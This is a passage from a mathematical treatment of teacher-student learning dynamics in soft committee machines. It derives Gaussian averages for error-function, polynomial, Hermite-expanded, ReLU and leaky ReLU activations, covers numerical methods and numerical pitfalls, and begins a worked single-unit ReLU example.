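$$\langle b\,F(a,c)\rangle=C_{12}\Big\langle\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\Big\rangle+C_{23}\Big\langle\frac{\partial F}{\partial c}\Big\rangle .$$

With $F=g'(a)g(c)$ this becomes

$$I_3=C_{12}\langle g''(a)g(c)\rangle+C_{23}\,J_2(a,c),$$

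which is true for any smooth activation. For the error function, $g''(a)=-a\,g'(a)$, so the unknown average on the right is $-\langle a\,g'(a)g(c)\rangle$, which is $-I_3$ with $b$ replaced by $a$. Applying the same identity to that case gives $\langle a\,g'(a)g(c)\rangle=C_{13}J_2(a,c)/(1+C_{11})$, and therefore

$$I_3=J_2(a,c)\left[C_{23}-\frac{C_{12}C_{13}}{1+C_{11}}\right],\qquad J_2(a,c)=\frac2\pi\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+C_{11})(1+C_{33})-C_{13}^2}} .$$

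Goldt and colleagues state the same result but write the expression under the root as $\Lambda_3$ without defining it.

In $I_4=\langle g'(a)g'(b)g(c)g(d)\rangle$, the two derivatives contribute the factor $J_2(a,b)$ and leave $c$ and $d$ with a new Gaussian distribution. The average of $g(c)g(d)$ over that distribution is the arcsine from $I_2$ with the new covariances. With a tilde marking the new covariances,

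$$I_4=\frac{4}{\pi^2\sqrt D}\,\arcsin\frac{\tilde C_{34}}{\sqrt{(1+\tilde C_{33})(1+\tilde C_{44})}},\qquad D=(1+C_{11})(1+C_{22})-C_{12}^2 .$$

A single formula gives all the new covariances. For $p$ and $q$ equal to 3 or 4,

$$\tilde C_{pq}=C_{pq}-\frac1D\Big[(1+C_{22})\,C_{1p}C_{1q}+(1+C_{11})\,C_{2p}C_{2q}-C_{12}\big(C_{1p}C_{2q}+C_{2p}C_{1q}\big)\Big].$$

Goldt and colleagues print the same result multiplied out, with a separate expression for each new covariance.

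These formulas remain well defined when the covariance matrix is singular, as it is whenever a student unit has the same weight vector as a teacher unit, because they divide only by determinants of the identity plus a covariance matrix, which are at least 1.

### The loss and the equations for one unit

Inserting $I_2$ into the generalisation error gives

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon_g=\frac1\pi\Big[&\sum_{i,k}v_iv_k\arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+Q_{kk})}}+\sum_{n,m}v^*_nv^*_m\arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{(1+T_{nn})(1+T_{mm})}}\\&-2\sum_{i,n}v_iv^*_n\arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+T_{nn})}}\Big].\end{aligned}$$

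Here the prefactor is $1/\pi$, because the $\tfrac12$ in the definition of the error cancels the factor of 2 in $I_2$. Inoue, Park and Okada's *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* gives the same expression for unit output weights, divided by a noise variance because the paper defines the error as a negative log-likelihood.

For $K=M=2$, with all output weights 1 and perpendicular teacher vectors of unit self-overlap, a random student with $Q$ equal to the identity and $R=0$ has an error of $\tfrac23$. A student with all weights zero always outputs zero and has an error of $\tfrac13$. The random student does worse because its output has the same variance as the teacher's but is uncorrelated with it.

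With one unit in each network, unit output weights and $T=1$, the equations of motion are short enough to write out:

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{1+Q-R^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{R}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right],$$

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{dQ}{d\alpha}={}&\frac{4\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{Q}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right]+\frac{2\eta^2\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2Q}}\\
&+\frac{4\eta^2}{\pi^2\sqrt{1+2Q}}\left[\arcsin\frac{Q}{1+3Q}+\arcsin\frac{1+2Q-2R^2}{2(1+2Q-R^2)}-2\arcsin\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(1+3Q)(1+2Q-R^2)}}\right].\end{aligned}$$

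At $R=Q=1$ the linear brackets vanish and the three arcsine terms sum to $\arcsin\tfrac14+\arcsin\tfrac14-2\arcsin\tfrac14=0$, so a perfect student stays where it is if there is no label noise. At $R=0$ and $Q=1$, $R$ grows at the rate $\eta/\pi$, so a single error-function unit starts to align with its teacher at once. Goldt and colleagues also give these equations and keep $T$ general in the equation for $R$, but their equation for $Q$ is correct only for $T=1$.

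### Linear and quadratic activations

For polynomial activations, every average is a polynomial in the overlaps, with coefficients that follow from Wick's theorem. To average a product of zero-mean Gaussian variables, we group the variables into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and sum over all possible pairings. For example, four variables can be paired in three ways, so $\langle a^2b^2\rangle=C_{11}C_{22}+2C_{12}^2$.

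| Average | $g(x)=x$ | $g(x)=x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $I_2$ | $C_{12}$ | $C_{11}C_{22}+2C_{12}^2$ |
| $J_2$ | $1$ | $4C_{12}$ |
| $I_3$ | $C_{23}$ | $2C_{12}C_{33}+4C_{13}C_{23}$ |
| $I_4$ | $C_{34}$ | $4C_{12}(C_{33}C_{44}+2C_{34}^2)+8C_{13}C_{23}C_{44}+8C_{14}C_{24}C_{33}+16C_{34}(C_{13}C_{24}+C_{14}C_{23})$ |

In the linear case the equation for the student–teacher overlaps is

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta v_i\Big[\sum_m v^*_mT_{nm}-\sum_j v_jR_{jn}\Big].$$

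The bracket does not depend on $i$, so all student units in a linear soft committee machine gain overlap with a given teacher unit at the same rate. Their initial differences in this overlap therefore stay constant, and the units do not specialise.

The quadratic case is tidier in matrix form. Set all output weights to 1 and write $\tau=\mathrm{tr}\,T-\mathrm{tr}\,Q$, which is the teacher's mean output minus the student's. Then

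$$\epsilon_g=\tfrac12\tau^2+\mathrm{tr}\,Q^2+\mathrm{tr}\,T^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}\,RR^\top,$$

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\eta\big[2\tau R+4(RT-QR)\big],$$

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{dQ}{d\alpha}={}&\eta\big[4\tau Q+8(RR^\top-Q^2)\big]\\&+4\eta^2\big[(2\epsilon_g+\sigma^2)Q+4\tau(RR^\top-Q^2)+8(Q^3-QRR^\top-RR^\top Q+RTR^\top)\big].\end{aligned}$$

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* also derives such equations with Wick's theorem. Its coefficients differ because it divides each output by the number of hidden units and omits the factor $\tfrac12$ from the loss.

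In the matrix equations for a quadratic student, every term in $dR/d\alpha$ contains $R$, so a student with exactly zero overlap never starts to learn the teacher's directions, unlike the error-function unit above. Replacing $Q$ by $OQO^\top$ and $R$ by $OR$, for any $K\times K$ orthogonal matrix $O$, leaves the loss unchanged. A quadratic student can therefore reproduce the teacher perfectly even when none of its units matches a single teacher unit.

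Higher-degree polynomials work the same way, but the number of pairings grows fast. $I_4$ involves six Gaussian factors and 15 pairings for $g(x)=x^2$, and ten factors and 945 pairings for $g(x)=x^3$. Many pairings give equal terms and can be grouped, but expanding the activation in a better set of polynomials avoids most of this bookkeeping.

### The Hermite expansion

The Hermite polynomials suit Gaussian averages because different ones are uncorrelated. The first four are $\mathrm{He}_0=1$, $\mathrm{He}_1=x$, $\mathrm{He}_2=x^2-1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3=x^3-3x$, and the whole family comes from expanding $\exp(sx-s^2/2)$ in powers of $s$, where $\mathrm{He}_\ell(x)$ multiplies $s^\ell/\ell!$. For two standard normal variables with correlation $c$,

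$$\big\langle e^{sa-s^2/2}\,e^{tb-t^2/2}\big\rangle=e^{stc}.$$

Comparing powers of $s$ and $t$ on the two sides shows that $\langle\mathrm{He}_\ell(a)\mathrm{He}_m(b)\rangle$ is $\ell!\,c^\ell$ for $\ell=m$ and zero otherwise. An activation with a finite mean square has the expansion

$$g(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(x),\qquad \mu_\ell=\langle g(z)\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)\rangle,$$

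with $z$ standard normal, so for unit variances $I_2$ is a power series in the correlation:

$$I_2=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,c^\ell .$$

Some works, such as *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021), divide the polynomials by $\sqrt{\ell!}$. The coefficients are then $b_\ell=\mu_\ell/\sqrt{\ell!}$, and the series becomes $\sum_\ell b_\ell^2c^\ell$.

Zhou and colleagues use the expansion to split a network into linear ($\ell=1$), quadratic ($\ell=2$) and higher-order components. The size of each coefficient helps predict when a network learns the corresponding component.

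The other averages follow from the same coefficients. Since $\langle g'(z)\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)\rangle=\mu_{\ell+1}$, differentiating the series for $I_2$ gives $J_2=\sum_\ell\mu_{\ell+1}^2c^\ell/\ell!$. The identity for $I_3$ gives

$$I_3=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{C_{13}^{\,\ell}}{\ell!}\big(C_{12}\,\mu_{\ell+2}\,\mu_\ell+C_{23}\,\mu_{\ell+1}^2\big).$$

Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024), in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, derive an equivalent series from a general expansion of the three-variable Gaussian density. If the variances are not 1, they expand the rescaled functions $g(\sqrt{C_{33}}\,z)$ and $g'(\sqrt{C_{11}}\,z)$ and replace the covariances by correlations. The coefficients, each only a one-dimensional integral, then depend on the lengths of the weight vectors, so a solver must recompute them as the student's vectors grow or shrink.

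The number of terms needed depends on the correlation $c$ and the smoothness of $g$. If we stop after order $L$, the error in $I_2$ is at most $|c|^{L+1}$ times the sum of the omitted $b_\ell^2$. Early in training, the correlations between student and teacher units are small, and a few terms suffice for almost any activation. When a student unit nearly matches a teacher unit, $c$ is close to 1 and its powers shrink slowly, so a few terms suffice only if the coefficients fall quickly.

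For the error function they do. At unit variances,

$$I_2=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac c2=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(c+\frac{c^3}{24}+\frac{3c^5}{640}+\cdots\Big),$$

and even at $c=1$ each nonzero term is less than a quarter of the one before. The linear term alone gives 95% of the value $\tfrac13$, and three terms come within 0.1% of it.

For less smooth activations, *Beyond ReLU* (2025) proves that if $g$ has $m$ derivatives with finite mean square under the normal distribution, $b_\ell$ falls faster than $\ell^{-m/2}$. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) uses a similar bound to limit the truncation error of $I_2$ at other variances. An activation's derivative is less smooth than the activation, so the series for $J_2$ and $I_3$ converge more slowly than the one for $I_2$. ReLU is a bad case because its derivative is a step function. *Effect of Activation Functions on the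 Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) points out that the step function's Hermite coefficients do not decay rapidly.

Citton and colleagues tested truncated series in the full equations for $K=M=2$, without the squared term. They compared the overlaps with exact solutions for the error function, ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A few terms were enough to make the relative error small, but ReLU had the largest error at every truncation order, which they attribute to its sharp corner. The error fell when the number of terms went from odd to even for ReLU and GELU, and from even to odd for the error function. This pattern comes from symmetry, since the error function has only odd Hermite terms, while ReLU has no odd terms above the second order, as *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) notes.

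The expansion also allows the student and teacher to have different activations, because $\mu_\ell^2$ in the student–teacher average becomes the product of the two networks' coefficients. Citton and colleagues used ten terms to compute learning curves for a GELU student and a teacher with the very similar swish activation. The student learned well, but its two vectors kept a small overlap even though the teacher's were perpendicular. With a ReLU teacher, students that used the error function or softplus, a smoothed ReLU, levelled off at a higher error than students whose activation was closer to ReLU.

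The squared term still takes a lot of computation. Citton and colleagues omit it because the series for $I_4$ has six nested sums that, unlike those for $I_3$, do not reduce to a single sum. Their learning curves therefore apply only to small learning rates.

### Numerical integration

If neither a closed form nor a short series is available, a computer can evaluate the averages directly. Gauss–Hermite quadrature replaces a Gaussian integral by a weighted sum over $n$ fixed points per variable and is exact for polynomials up to degree $2n-1$. To apply it to correlated pre-activations, one writes them as linear combinations of independent standard normal variables. Like the Hermite series, quadrature works well for smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent and poorly for functions with corners, because polynomials approximate corners poorly.

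The number of evaluations grows as $n$ to the power of the number of variables. With 20 points per variable, a two-variable average takes 400 evaluations and a four-variable one takes 160,000. Numerical integration is still practical for $I_3$ with a smooth activation, because the integration by parts above reduces $I_3$ to two-variable averages. For $K=M=2$, the linear terms contain only 32 values of $I_3$, each of which needs two such averages. This makes about 26,000 evaluations per time step, which a modern computer can do in a fraction of a second. Citton and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this case when they call naive numerical integration practically infeasible.

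With 17 units in each network, computing the $I_4$ integrals by quadrature would take about 50 billion evaluations per time step. Random sampling takes less computation because it does not treat each $I_4$ separately. One draws many sets of the $K+M$ pre-activations from the Gaussian distribution with covariance $C$, computes the error $e$ for each set, and averages $(e^2+\sigma^2)g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)$ for all pairs $i,k$ at once. Ten thousand draws typically give an accuracy of a few per cent, and making the result ten times more accurate requires a hundred times as many draws.

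## Gaussian integrals for ReLU and leaky ReLU

The derivative of ReLU is the step function $H(x)$, which is 1 for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$. Its value at zero does not matter, because a Gaussian pre-activation is zero with probability zero. A factor of $g'$ in an average therefore removes the inputs on which the unit is off. The resulting averages depend on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. As before, the subscripts of $C$ refer to the arguments of an average by position, and $\theta_{pq}$ is the angle between the weight vectors of arguments $p$ and $q$, so that $\cos\theta_{pq}=C_{pq}/\sqrt{C_{pp}C_{qq}}$.

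### Two variables: J2 and I2

Two pre-activations $a$ and $b$ whose weight vectors form the angle $\theta$ have the polar form

$$a=\sqrt{C_{11}}\,r\cos\varphi,\qquad b=\sqrt{C_{22}}\,r\cos(\varphi-\theta),$$

where $\varphi$ is uniform on the circle and $r^2$ is independent of it with mean 2. Both are positive when $\varphi$ lies between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, an arc of length $\pi-\theta$. The average $J_2=\langle H(a)H(b)\rangle$ is the probability of this event:

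$$J_2=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

For $I_2$, integrate the product $ab$ over the same arc:

$$I_2=\frac{\sqrt{C_{11}C_{22}}}{\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi=\frac{\sqrt{C_{11}C_{22}}}{2\pi}\big[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big].$$

Write $c_{12}=C_{12}/\sqrt{C_{11}C_{22}}$ for the correlation, which equals $\cos\theta$. Since $\pi-\theta=\arccos(-c_{12})$, the result in terms of covariances is

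$$I_2=\frac{C_{12}\arccos(-c_{12})+\sqrt{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}}{2\pi}.$$

For identical units of variance 1, the formula gives $\tfrac12$, which is correct because ReLU keeps the positive half of a variable whose mean square is 1. It gives 0 for units with opposite weight vectors, which are never active together, and $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$ for perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. *An Application of the Holonomic Gradient Method to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024), which computes such integrals from the differential equations they satisfy, lists the same expressions for $I_2$ and $J_2$.

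The value for perpendicular vectors is the main difference from the error function, for which $I_2$ vanishes. Pre-activations of perpendicular units are independent, so $I_2$ is the product of the two mean outputs. An odd activation has mean zero, but the mean output of a ReLU unit is $\sqrt{Q_{ii}/(2\pi)}$, or 0.4 for a unit of variance 1. Perpendicular ReLU units therefore still affect each other's training. For a soft committee machine under gradient flow, $H(\lambda)\lambda=g(\lambda)$ simplifies the equation for the squared length of a student vector to

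$$\frac{dQ_{ii}}{d\alpha}=2\eta\Big[\sum_m I_2(i,m)-\sum_j I_2(i,j)\Big].$$

Each perpendicular teacher unit adds $\eta\sqrt{Q_{ii}T_{mm}}/\pi$ to this rate, and each perpendicular student unit subtracts $\eta\sqrt{Q_{ii}Q_{jj}}/\pi$. The student can therefore move its mean output toward the teacher's by changing the lengths of its weight vectors, before any of them points in a useful direction.

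The mean output also changes the error of an untrained student. For $K=M=2$ with perpendicular vectors of unit overlap and $R=0$, the error is $1-1/\pi$, or 0.68, while a student with zero weights has an error of 0.66. For the error function, these values were $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. The random ReLU student is only slightly worse than the zero-weight one because it has the right mean. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, divide the outputs by $\sqrt K$ and find an error of $\tfrac12-1/(2\pi)$, about 0.341, for uncorrelated students with any number of hidden units. Multiplying this by 2 gives the value above for $K=2$. Their sigmoidal unit, $1+\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, also has a positive mean, but it is the same for every weight vector, so it cancels between a student and a teacher with the same number of hidden units. For ReLU units,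 the means cancel only if the lengths of the weight vectors match too.

A result of Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, provides another check on $I_2$. Suppose both units of a student point along the bisector of two teacher vectors of length one. If $s$ is their combined length and $\psi$ the angle between the teacher vectors, the loss is $s^2/4-2s\,I_2+\text{const}$, where $I_2$ is the value for unit vectors at the angle $\psi/2$. The minimum is at

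$$s=4I_2=\frac2\pi\Big[\sin\frac\psi2+\Big(\pi-\frac\psi2\Big)\cos\frac\psi2\Big],$$

which is exactly the length that Li and colleagues derive for this stationary point. For perpendicular teacher vectors it is about 1.51.

At unit variance, $I_2$ is the arc-cosine kernel (Wang, 2026, *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*). A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. In kernel methods, the two vectors are usually fixed inputs and the average is over random Gaussian weights. Here the weights are fixed and the average is over random inputs, but the integral is the same because the inner product is symmetric. Formulas from the literature on kernels and very wide networks therefore apply here, apart from a factor of 2 in some definitions.

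### Three variables: I3

The average $I_3=\langle H(a)\,b\,g(c)\rangle$ contains one variable, $b$, that no step function restricts. We can remove it by splitting $b$ into its linear regression on $a$ and $c$ and a remainder:

$$b=\beta_a a+\beta_c c+\text{remainder}.$$

For Gaussian variables the remainder is independent of $a$ and $c$ and has mean zero, so it drops out. This leaves two averages over the arc used above:

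$$I_3=\beta_a\langle g(a)g(c)\rangle+\beta_c\langle H(a)\,g(c)^2\rangle .$$

The first average is $I_2$. The second is a similar integral with $\cos^2\varphi$, and with $\theta=\theta_{13}$ and $\Delta=C_{11}C_{33}-C_{13}^2$ the two are

$$\langle g(a)g(c)\rangle=\frac{\sqrt\Delta+C_{13}(\pi-\theta)}{2\pi},\qquad \langle H(a)g(c)^2\rangle=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big[C_{33}(\pi-\theta)+\frac{C_{13}}{C_{11}}\sqrt\Delta\Big].$$

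There is no need to solve for the regression coefficients. Collect the terms in $\pi-\theta$, whose factor is $\beta_aC_{13}+\beta_cC_{33}$. This is the covariance of the regression with $c$, which must equal $C_{23}$. The factor of $\sqrt\Delta$ is $(\beta_aC_{11}+\beta_cC_{13})/C_{11}$, which equals $C_{12}/C_{11}$ for the same reason. Hence

$$I_3=\frac{1}{2\pi}\left[C_{23}\arccos\!\left(-\frac{C_{13}}{\sqrt{C_{11}C_{33}}}\right)+\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}}\sqrt{C_{11}C_{33}-C_{13}^2}\right].$$

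Huang and colleagues print the formula in this form, with indices that start at 0. Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, who derived the equations of motion for ReLU students, have an arcsine instead:

$$I_3=\frac{C_{12}\sqrt{C_{11}C_{33}-C_{13}^2}}{2\pi C_{11}}+\frac{C_{23}}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{C_{13}}{\sqrt{C_{11}C_{33}}}\right)+\frac{C_{23}}{4}.$$

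The two are the same, because $\arccos(-x)=\pi/2+\arcsin x$ and the term $\pi/2$, multiplied by $C_{23}/(2\pi)$, gives $C_{23}/4$.

Integration by parts gives the same result. The identity $I_3=C_{12}\langle g''(a)g(c)\rangle+C_{23}J_2(a,c)$ from the previous section also holds for ReLU if $g''$ is the delta function, an infinitely narrow peak at zero with area 1. The delta function fixes $a$ at 0, where the density of $a$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi C_{11}}$ and $c$ has the reduced variance $\Delta/C_{11}$, so $\langle\delta(a)g(c)\rangle=\sqrt\Delta/(2\pi C_{11})$. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) uses this method to compute the gradient of a ReLU network that learns a linear function.

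The formula is easier to interpret without the factor $b$. For a student vector $w$ and another unit's vector $u$ at an angle $\theta$, with pre-activations $a$ and $c$,

$$\langle H(a)\,g(c)\,x\rangle\;\propto\;(\pi-\theta)\,u+|u|\sin\theta\,\frac{w}{|w|}.$$

A teacher unit with weight vector $u$ thus moves the student vector towards $u$, in proportion to the fraction of inputs on which both units are active, and also lengthens the student vector. Other student units have the opposite effect, moving the student vector away from their own weight vectors and shortening it. Li and colleagues write their stationary-point conditions in terms of the same coefficients.

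If the student starts with $R=0$ and the teacher vectors are perpendicular with unit self-overlap, $I_3(i,n,n)=\tfrac14$ and the other terms in $dR_{in}/d\alpha$ vanish. Every student–teacher overlap therefore starts growing immediately, at the initial rate $\eta/4$, so the student learns from the start, as it does with the error function.

### Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\gamma$ instead of setting them to zero. It is a mixture of a linear function and ReLU:

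$$g_\gamma(x)=\gamma x+(1-\gamma)\max(x,0).$$

Inserting this into $I_2$ gives a linear part $\gamma^2C_{12}$, a ReLU part with the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$, and two cross terms. Each cross term contains an average such as $\langle a\max(b,0)\rangle$. Reversing the signs of $a$ and $b$ leaves their distribution unchanged, so the inputs with $b>0$ contribute exactly half of $\langle ab\rangle$, and the average is $C_{12}/2$. The cross terms add up to $\gamma(1-\gamma)C_{12}$, and

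$$I_2^{\gamma}=\gamma\,C_{12}+(1-\gamma)^2I_2.$$

The same symmetry gives

$$I_3^{\gamma}=\gamma\,C_{23}+(1-\gamma)^2I_3,\qquad J_2^{\gamma}=\gamma+(1-\gamma)^2J_2.$$

Each average is thus $\gamma$ times its value for a linear activation plus $(1-\gamma)^2$ times its value for ReLU. Huang and colleagues give the formulas for $I_2$ and $I_3$. With $\gamma=0.01$, the leak they tested, the ReLU value is multiplied by about 0.98. Their student networks again had units pointing away from the teacher's, a feature of the local minima of ReLU networks.

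The pattern does not extend to $I_4$, which contains four factors of $g$ or $g'$. Expanding it gives $(1-\gamma)^4$ times the ReLU value plus elementary terms with at most three step functions each.

### Four variables: I4 and the squared term

For ReLU, $I_4=\langle H(a)H(b)g(c)g(d)\rangle$ is the average of $cd$ over the inputs for which all four pre-activations are positive, with zero for all other inputs. Integrating by parts in $c$ gives

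$$\begin{aligned}I_4={}&C_{34}P_4+C_{13}\langle\delta(a)H(b)H(c)g(d)\rangle\\&+C_{23}\langle\delta(b)H(a)H(c)g(d)\rangle+C_{33}\langle\delta(c)H(a)H(b)g(d)\rangle,\end{aligned}$$

where $P_4$ is the probability that all four variables are positive. In the other terms, a delta function fixes one variable at zero. A further integration by parts fixes a second one, and the remaining average is the probability that two Gaussian variables are positive, which is an angle divided by $2\pi$. These terms therefore consist of square roots and angles, and the only obstacle is $P_4$.

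Geometry explains why four variables are harder than three. A linear change of coordinates makes the variables independent and turns the condition that they are all positive into a wedge with its tip at the origin. With two variables, the wedge cuts an arc out of a circle. With three it cuts a triangle out of a sphere, whose area is the sum of its angles minus $\pi$, so

$$P_3=\frac18+\frac{\arcsin c_{12}+\arcsin c_{13}+\arcsin c_{23}}{4\pi}$$

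for variables with correlations $c_{pq}$. With four variables, the wedge cuts a curved tetrahedron out of the sphere in four-dimensional space, and its volume has no general elementary formula. *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013), a review of how long random processes keep the same sign, likewise reports closed forms for up to three variables and none for four or more. Special cases can still be easy. If $a$ and $b$ are independent of $c$ and $d$, for instance, $P_4$ is the product of two values of $J_2$.

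Many of the averages in the equations do not involve four different units. Since $H^2=H$ and $Hg=g$, a repeated unit reduces the number of variables. In the equation for $Q_{ii}$, both derivatives belong to the same unit, so at most three variables occur. Integration by parts then gives

$$\langle H(a)g(c)g(d)\rangle=\sqrt{C_{33}C_{44}}\left[P_3\cos\theta_{34}+\frac{\sin\theta_{34}+\sin(\theta_{13}+\theta_{14})}{4\pi}\right],$$

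where $a$, $c$ and $d$ are arguments 1, 3 and 4, and $P_3$ is the probability that all three are positive. With $a=c$ this reduces to $I_2$, as it should. The squared term in the equations for the lengths of the student vectors is therefore elementary for networks of any size.

The equations for $Q_{ik}$ with $i\neq k$ contain averages over four different units, but $P_4$ always comes with the factor $C_{34}$, which is zero when units 3 and 4 are perpendicular teacher units. The equations for a student with two hidden units and a teacher with perpendicular vectors therefore don't need $P_4$, because every remaining average repeats a unit. With $K=3$, the terms with three different student units and a teacher unit contain $R_{jn}P_4$, so $P_4$ cannot be avoided.

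### What researchers do about the squared term

Straat and Biehl kept the squared term only for $K=M=1$, which the next section works out, and studied larger networks in the limit of small learning rates. Their teacher vectors are perpendicular, so they could also have kept the term for their students with two units, but not for their example with $K=3$ and $M=2$. *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020), a study of teachers that change during training, drops the term for $K=M=2$, stating that it "could not be obtained analytically". The term can be obtained analytically in this case too, because the teacher vectors stay perpendicular.

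That study also compared the equations without the squared term to the average of ten simulated runs at $N=500$ and $\eta=0.05$. The simulated errors on the plateau and at the end of training nearly matched the predictions, for both fixed and changing teachers. The plateau lengths differed, but they are sensitive to small differences in the starting overlaps, so the comparison gives little information about how the squared term affects timing. The results support dropping the term at $\eta=0.05$ but cannot show at what learning rate the approximation fails.

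Other works avoid evaluating $I_4$. Li and colleagues study gradient flow, where it does not arise. Huang and colleagues write out the equations for stochastic gradient descent, including $I_4$, but evaluate only $I_2$ and $I_3$ and integrate the gradient-flow equations. Goldt and colleagues used experiments to find the final error of ReLU students with noisy labels. The theory in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) covers hidden layers that grow with the input dimension, but it assumes an activation function with three bounded derivatives. This excludes ReLU, which appears only in the paper's simulations.

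Anyone who needs the full term at larger learning rates can compute it numerically. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) reduces $P_4$ to arcsines and three one-dimensional integrals. With 20 points for each integral, one value of $P_4$ takes 60 evaluations, compared with 160,000 for the four-dimensional quadrature of the previous section. Even for $K=M=17$, which requires 334,084 values of $I_4$, a time step takes only about 20 million evaluations. When two weight vectors are nearly parallel, the integrands become steep and need more points. The exact values for two and three variables are useful for testing the code, and *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) uses cases of this kind to test general methods for computing Gaussian probabilities.

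Random sampling of the pre-activations, as described for the error function, works unchanged for ReLU. The corner that makes quadrature inaccurate does not harm it. Each draw adds a vector multiplied by its own transpose to the squared term, so the sampled term has no negative eigenvalues, and adding it to $Q$ cannot produce an impossible set of overlaps.

The label-noise part of the squared term requires only $J_2$. If the student can represent the teacher, its squared error late in training at a small learning rate is much smaller than the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The $J_2$ part then dominates, so equations that keep $J_2$ but omit $I_4$ are a better approximation than gradient flow.

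### Numerical hazards

Both published forms of $I_3$ divide by $C_{11}$, which is $Q_{ii}$ in the equations of motion. The division is harmless on paper because the terms in the numerator shrink as well. It is safer to write

$$I_3=\frac{\sqrt{C_{22}C_{33}}}{2\pi}\big[\cos\theta_{12}\sin\theta_{13}+(\pi-\theta_{13})\cos\theta_{23}\big],$$

which shows that the length of the first unit's vector has no effect, as one would expect, since $H(a)$ depends only on the sign of $a$. The direction still matters, and a vector of length zero has none. Li and colleagues therefore require nonzero initial vectors.

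Huang and colleagues describe surplus units whose vectors shrink to zero when the student has more units than the teacher. In the gradient-flow equation above, the rate of change of $Q_{ii}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{Q_{ii}}$ when $Q_{ii}$ is small, so the length does not change more slowly as it approaches zero. A shrinking unit can therefore reach zero length in a finite time, and a solver with a fixed step may then jump to a negative $Q_{ii}$, whose square root is undefined. Taking shorter steps near zero helps, as does removing a unit once its length is negligible and gradient flow would shrink it further.

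The other common failure happens when training succeeds. As a student unit aligns with its teacher unit, their correlation approaches 1, and rounding can produce a value such as 1.0000000000000002. The arccosine of this number is undefined, and so is the square root of the slightly negative $\Delta$. Programs usually clip correlations to the range from $-1$ to 1. It is better to set negative values of $\Delta$ to zero, compute the angle from $\sqrt\Delta$ and $C_{13}$ with the two-argument arctangent, and take the sine and cosine of that angle. Otherwise, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ in the correlation can cause mismatched errors of about $10^{-8}$ in the angle and in $\sqrt\Delta$. When a unit is paired with itself, the program should set $\theta=0$ directly.

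Clipping should correct only rounding errors. A correlation of 1.001 means the solver has left the set of possible overlaps, usually because its step was too long. Huang and colleagues list the conditions $|Q_{ij}|\le\sqrt{Q_{ii}Q_{jj}}$ and $|R_{in}|\le\sqrt{Q_{ii}T_{nn}}$, but checking pairs is not enough. For example, three unit vectors cannot all have correlations of $-0.6$ with one another, although each pair is allowed, and the formula for $P_3$ gives a probability of $-0.03$ for these correlations.

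Under gradient flow, one can avoid the problem by integrating the student's weight vectors instead of the overlaps. Overlaps computed from vectors always satisfy the conditions, apart from rounding. An input space of $K+M$ dimensions is enough, because the equations are exact for any input dimension and vectors with any possible set of starting overlaps exist in $K+M$ dimensions.

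## A worked example: one ReLU unit learning another

With one hidden unit in each network, only two overlaps change: $R$, between student and teacher, and $Q$, the squared length of the student vector divided by $N$. Every average in the equations for $R$ and $Q$ has a closed form, including those in the squared term, so a pocket calculator is enough to follow the early part of learning. In this example both output weights are 1, the labels have no noise and $T=1$.

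### Assembling the equations

A ReLU student changes only on inputs with $\lambda>0$, where its error is $e=g(\rho)-\lambda$. With the step function $H$ marking these inputs, the general equations reduce to

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\eta\langle H(\lambda)\,e\,\rho\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ}{d\alpha}=2\eta\langle H(\lambda)\,e\,\lambda\rangle+\eta^2\langle H(\lambda)\,e^2\rangle .$$

Multiplying out the error leaves four averages. Two of them are half of an ordinary covariance, because the student is active on exactly half of all inputs: $\langle H(\lambda)\lambda\rho\rangle=R/2$ and $\langle H(\lambda)\lambda^2\rangle=Q/2$. The other two contain the teacher's output and follow from the formulas for $I_3$ and $I_2$ in the previous section. With $c=R/\sqrt Q$, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, they are

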